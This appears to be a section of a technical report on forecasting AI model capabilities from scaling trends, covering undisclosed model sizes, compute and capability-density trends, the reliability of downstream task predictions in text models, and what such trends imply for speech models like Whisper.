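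### Sizes that developers do not publish

Premise 5 is that the sizes of future models can be foreseen, but outsiders often do not know the sizes of current ones. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years while estimated training compute has kept rising, but this plateau may hold only for developers that still disclose their counts. The institute's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* adds that the industry as a whole is opaque about training data and compute.

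Outsiders can estimate a model's undisclosed size from its speed and price, but the estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of two. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) proposes estimating size from how accurately a model answers factual questions. A model can reason its way to many answers, but it has to store arbitrary facts, such as the year a small museum opened, and storing them takes parameters. Li, of the start-up Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity and fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of size for 93 text models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

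The line has an *R*² of 0.91. When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% interval for a new model's size is about a factor of three either way, which is the range used in the example above. Estimates for individual models also depend on how Li scores the answers, and a model that refuses many questions looks smaller than it is.

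Even if this method were precise, it would be of limited use to a forecaster. It needs a finished model that can answer questions, and by then anyone can measure the ability directly. It could help reconstruct a past trend from models of undisclosed size, but it cannot estimate the size of a future model.

### When the next model is not the larger one

Training compute for OpenAI's text models used to increase roughly a hundredfold from one numbered generation to the next. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 broke this pattern. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI released GPT-5 later and it did better on many tasks.

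Epoch AI's explanation concerns the balance between pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, in which developers teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made extra post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training instead of $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI used the new methods on a smaller model because applying them to one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and experimentation.

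These figures are outside estimates, and they exclude the experiments that precede a training run. Epoch AI also expected the dip to be temporary, and predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. But the dip was not isolated. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. The training compute of the most compute-intensive models grew about fivefold a year over the same general period, a rate that implies a 56-fold increase in two and a half years.

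*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, uses eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. The models have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Meta released them within eight months. GPT-4.5 had ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and its scores were on or above the trend line for that amount of compute. But Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. The trend forecast GPT-4.5's scores fairly well but did not predict that a smaller model would be better at coding.

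The best argument for premise 5 is based on compute. If a speech developer's compute grew fivefold a year, it would have 125 times as much after three years. Dividing that compute between model size and data with Cuervo and Marxer's exponents would make the best model 11 times as large as today's, while Manakul and colleagues' exponents would make it 6 times as large. That difference is tolerable compared with a factor of three either way. But the estimate assumes that a speech developer's budget grows like those of the largest text developers, that the training method stays the same, and that the developer builds the model with the lowest loss and not a cheaper one. Training methods can easily change, as GPT-5 shows.

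### The same score with fewer parameters

A size trend also goes out of date when developers learn to get more from each parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this with "capability density", which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to score as well as a given model, divided by that model's actual number of parameters. A 2-billion-parameter model that matches a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Calculating density also requires a size trend, because it depends on how the reference model's scores change with size.

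Among open text models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, and Li cites a later figure of about 3.5 months. At those rates, a developer could match today's best models of a given size a year from now with between a twelfth and an eleventh of the parameters. Tsinghua University, whose researchers proposed the law, attributes the gains to better model designs, training algorithms and data processing. If speech models improved that fast, a year of these gains would be worth slightly more than the tenfold increase in size in the worked example. But the rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference model, and the law describes text models.

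Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to careful selection of the training data. But in the same chapter, OLMo 3 scores 78.1% on a 2025 mathematics competition, the lowest in a group whose other members all score above 91%.

Li's results suggest that the model size needed for some abilities does not shrink over time. Across 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy on the factual questions rose by 0.0013 a month at a given size, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 95% interval included zero. The density law implies a rate of 0.0129 a month, ten times as high. Li concludes that reasoning can be compressed into fewer parameters but arbitrary facts cannot. This is one author's preprint, and Li chose the questions to be incompressible, but the distinction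 could matter for speech. Larger OWLS models mainly improved at writing words in the right characters, which is closer to stored knowledge than to reasoning. If Li is right, better training might substitute for size more slowly in that skill than in tasks that require reasoning.

### How well researchers can predict task scores in text models

Text models are the best place to test whether anyone can forecast scores from smaller models, because researchers have trained so many of them. The most encouraging result is from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and forecast scores in three steps. They fitted a formula for loss as a function of compute and of the number of training tokens per parameter. Then they fitted a second formula, relating loss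 to the average error rate on 17 tasks:

average error = *ε* − *k* × exp(−*γ* × loss)

Here *ε*, *k* and *γ* are constants estimated from the models. As loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error shrinks. The last step is to put the loss predicted by the first formula into the second.

The second fit used only six training runs, hardly more than the five Whisper sizes, with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Gadre and colleagues used it to predict the errors of a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose training took 20 times as much compute as the six runs together. They repeated this with three sources of training text. The table gives the gap between predicted and actual error rate, as a percentage of the actual one:

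| Task | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 29.0 | 5.2 | 26.1 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 15.0 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| Science questions using common knowledge (OpenBookQA) | 16.8 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| Choice of sentence ending (HellaSwag) | 79.6 | 25.7 | 82.0 |

The forecast of the average is very accurate, but forecasts for some single tasks are too far off to be useful. The smallest errors are probably partly luck, because the same method missed the average for another large model by 3.6%. The forecast is also fragile, since leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter run raises the 0.05% error to 10.64%. Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from 46 by requiring that at least one model with 154 million parameters beat guessing by 10 points. This excludes tasks on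 which small models' scores don't help predict a larger model's. They report that adding tasks near the level of guessing does not invalidate their results.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores either fell, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend. The two papers largely agree about the data but differ in what they predict. An average can be used to compare two training recipes, but predicting whether a model will acquire a particular ability requires a single-task forecast, which was unreliable for most of these tasks.

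Trends on the same task can also change with the set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared the results with another group's on 10 tasks that both had used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, and the two studies had given the models different numbers of answer choices. The second study found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues caution that they relied on two existing projects, which may share biases, and that better methods could still make forecasts from such trends reliable.

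#### Why the right answer is harder to predict than its probability

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines the problem in five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.4. It chooses correctly if it gives each wrong answer 0.2, but wrongly if it gives one of them the remaining 0.6. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with compute, as well as that of the right one.

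Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the score on each of a set of difficult science questions followed compute. When the score was the probability of the right answer alone, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they divided this probability by the total for the listed choices, and lower still when they counted correct answers. A continuous measure that uses the probabilities of all the choices did not restore the link. Schaeffer's 2023 "mirage" paper showed that a smoother metric can turn a jump into a gradual rise, but these results suggest that the rise may still be hard to predict.

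Whisper's sound classification has this structure. Its decoder may give "The speaker is feeling sad" a steadily higher probability for sad voices as the model grows, but the answer depends on whether the probabilities of the other seven sentences rise faster. Prior matching does not correct for a wrong label whose probability rises on a particular recording.

#### Learning the curves from other models

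One response is to forecast without assuming a formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network of 19.5 million parameters to continue accuracy curves. They trained it on data from 144 training runs of text models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts the rest of its accuracy curves. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves fitted to each task, even though the logistic curves used the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have.

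The test included models of up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture. The logistic curves had about four times as much error on these unfamiliar models as on repeat runs of familiar ones. The network's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the actual scores, close to the intended share. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would end up better 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves and 50% for chance.

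How much the method helps depends on the task. On HellaSwag the error fell from 4.0 points to 0.5, but on BoolQ it fell only from 6.5 to 5.3, not far below the 7.0 that comes from always guessing the task's average. The method covers tasks with fixed answers and has not been tried on generated text. A more important limit for long-range forecasts is that it needs data from the start of the training run it predicts. A developer can use it early in a run to decide whether to continue, but not to forecast the abilities of a model that nobody has started training.

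### Trends over time instead of size

Release dates are public even when sizes are not, so a forecaster can plot ability against time. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which puts text models from different developers on one scale. Three models that came out within two weeks of each other in February 2026 show what a date leaves open:

| Model | Developer | Index score | Uncertainty range |
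|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.3 | 152.4 to 163.1 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 146.6 | 143.9 to 153.0 |

The two leaders are indistinguishable, and the third is about 10 points behind. A forecaster therefore has to specify whose models a time trend describes, usually the best at each date.

The advantage of such a trend over a size trend is that it combines the effects of larger models, more data and better training, so the forecaster does not need to know which of them a developer will choose next. GPT-5 is a problem for a forecast from training compute but may fit a trend over time. The density law works the same way, as does the calculation in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In that calculation, the best open models that run on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47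 on another combined index in 24 months. The laptop limits how large a model can be, so a forecast from size alone would have missed most of that gain.

Time does not itself improve capability, so a time trend continues only if developers keep increasing what they put in, and some of those increases cannot last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute for reasoning could grow tenfold every four months, and judged in September 2025 that such growth could continue for little more than a year before it matched the whole training budget. A time trend does not account for that limit, whereas a model based on size, data and compute at least has variables that could represent it.

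None of these forecasts uses speech models. The nearest equivalent in speech is Cuervo and Marxer's 2024 projection, which a different training method overtook within a year.

### What a speech trend can contribute

A trend in speech models best supports a forecast for the next size up in the same family, trained on the same data in the same way. Work on text models suggests predicting an average over many tasks, using loss as an intermediate step, including at least one fairly large model in the fit, and writing down the forecast and its interval before testing the new model. Manakul and colleagues came close to this when they used 64 smaller training runs to predict the scores of four final models. For zero-shot sound classification, no published family has enough sizes and intermediate scores to do this properly, although a developer who saved the model at regular points during training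 could produce the intermediate scores with little extra compute.

A speech trend is also a reason to test larger models on tasks that nobody trained them for. Such tests need only a few label sentences and a set of labelled clips, and they can reveal losses that don't show up in transcription scores, as they did for Whisper large-v3. The tests should include tasks on which scores have risen with each model size, since the next model may become good enough for people to start relying on it. They should also include tasks on which every smaller model is near guessing, because a trend line predicts no change there, and forecasts for text models have been least dependable on such tasks.
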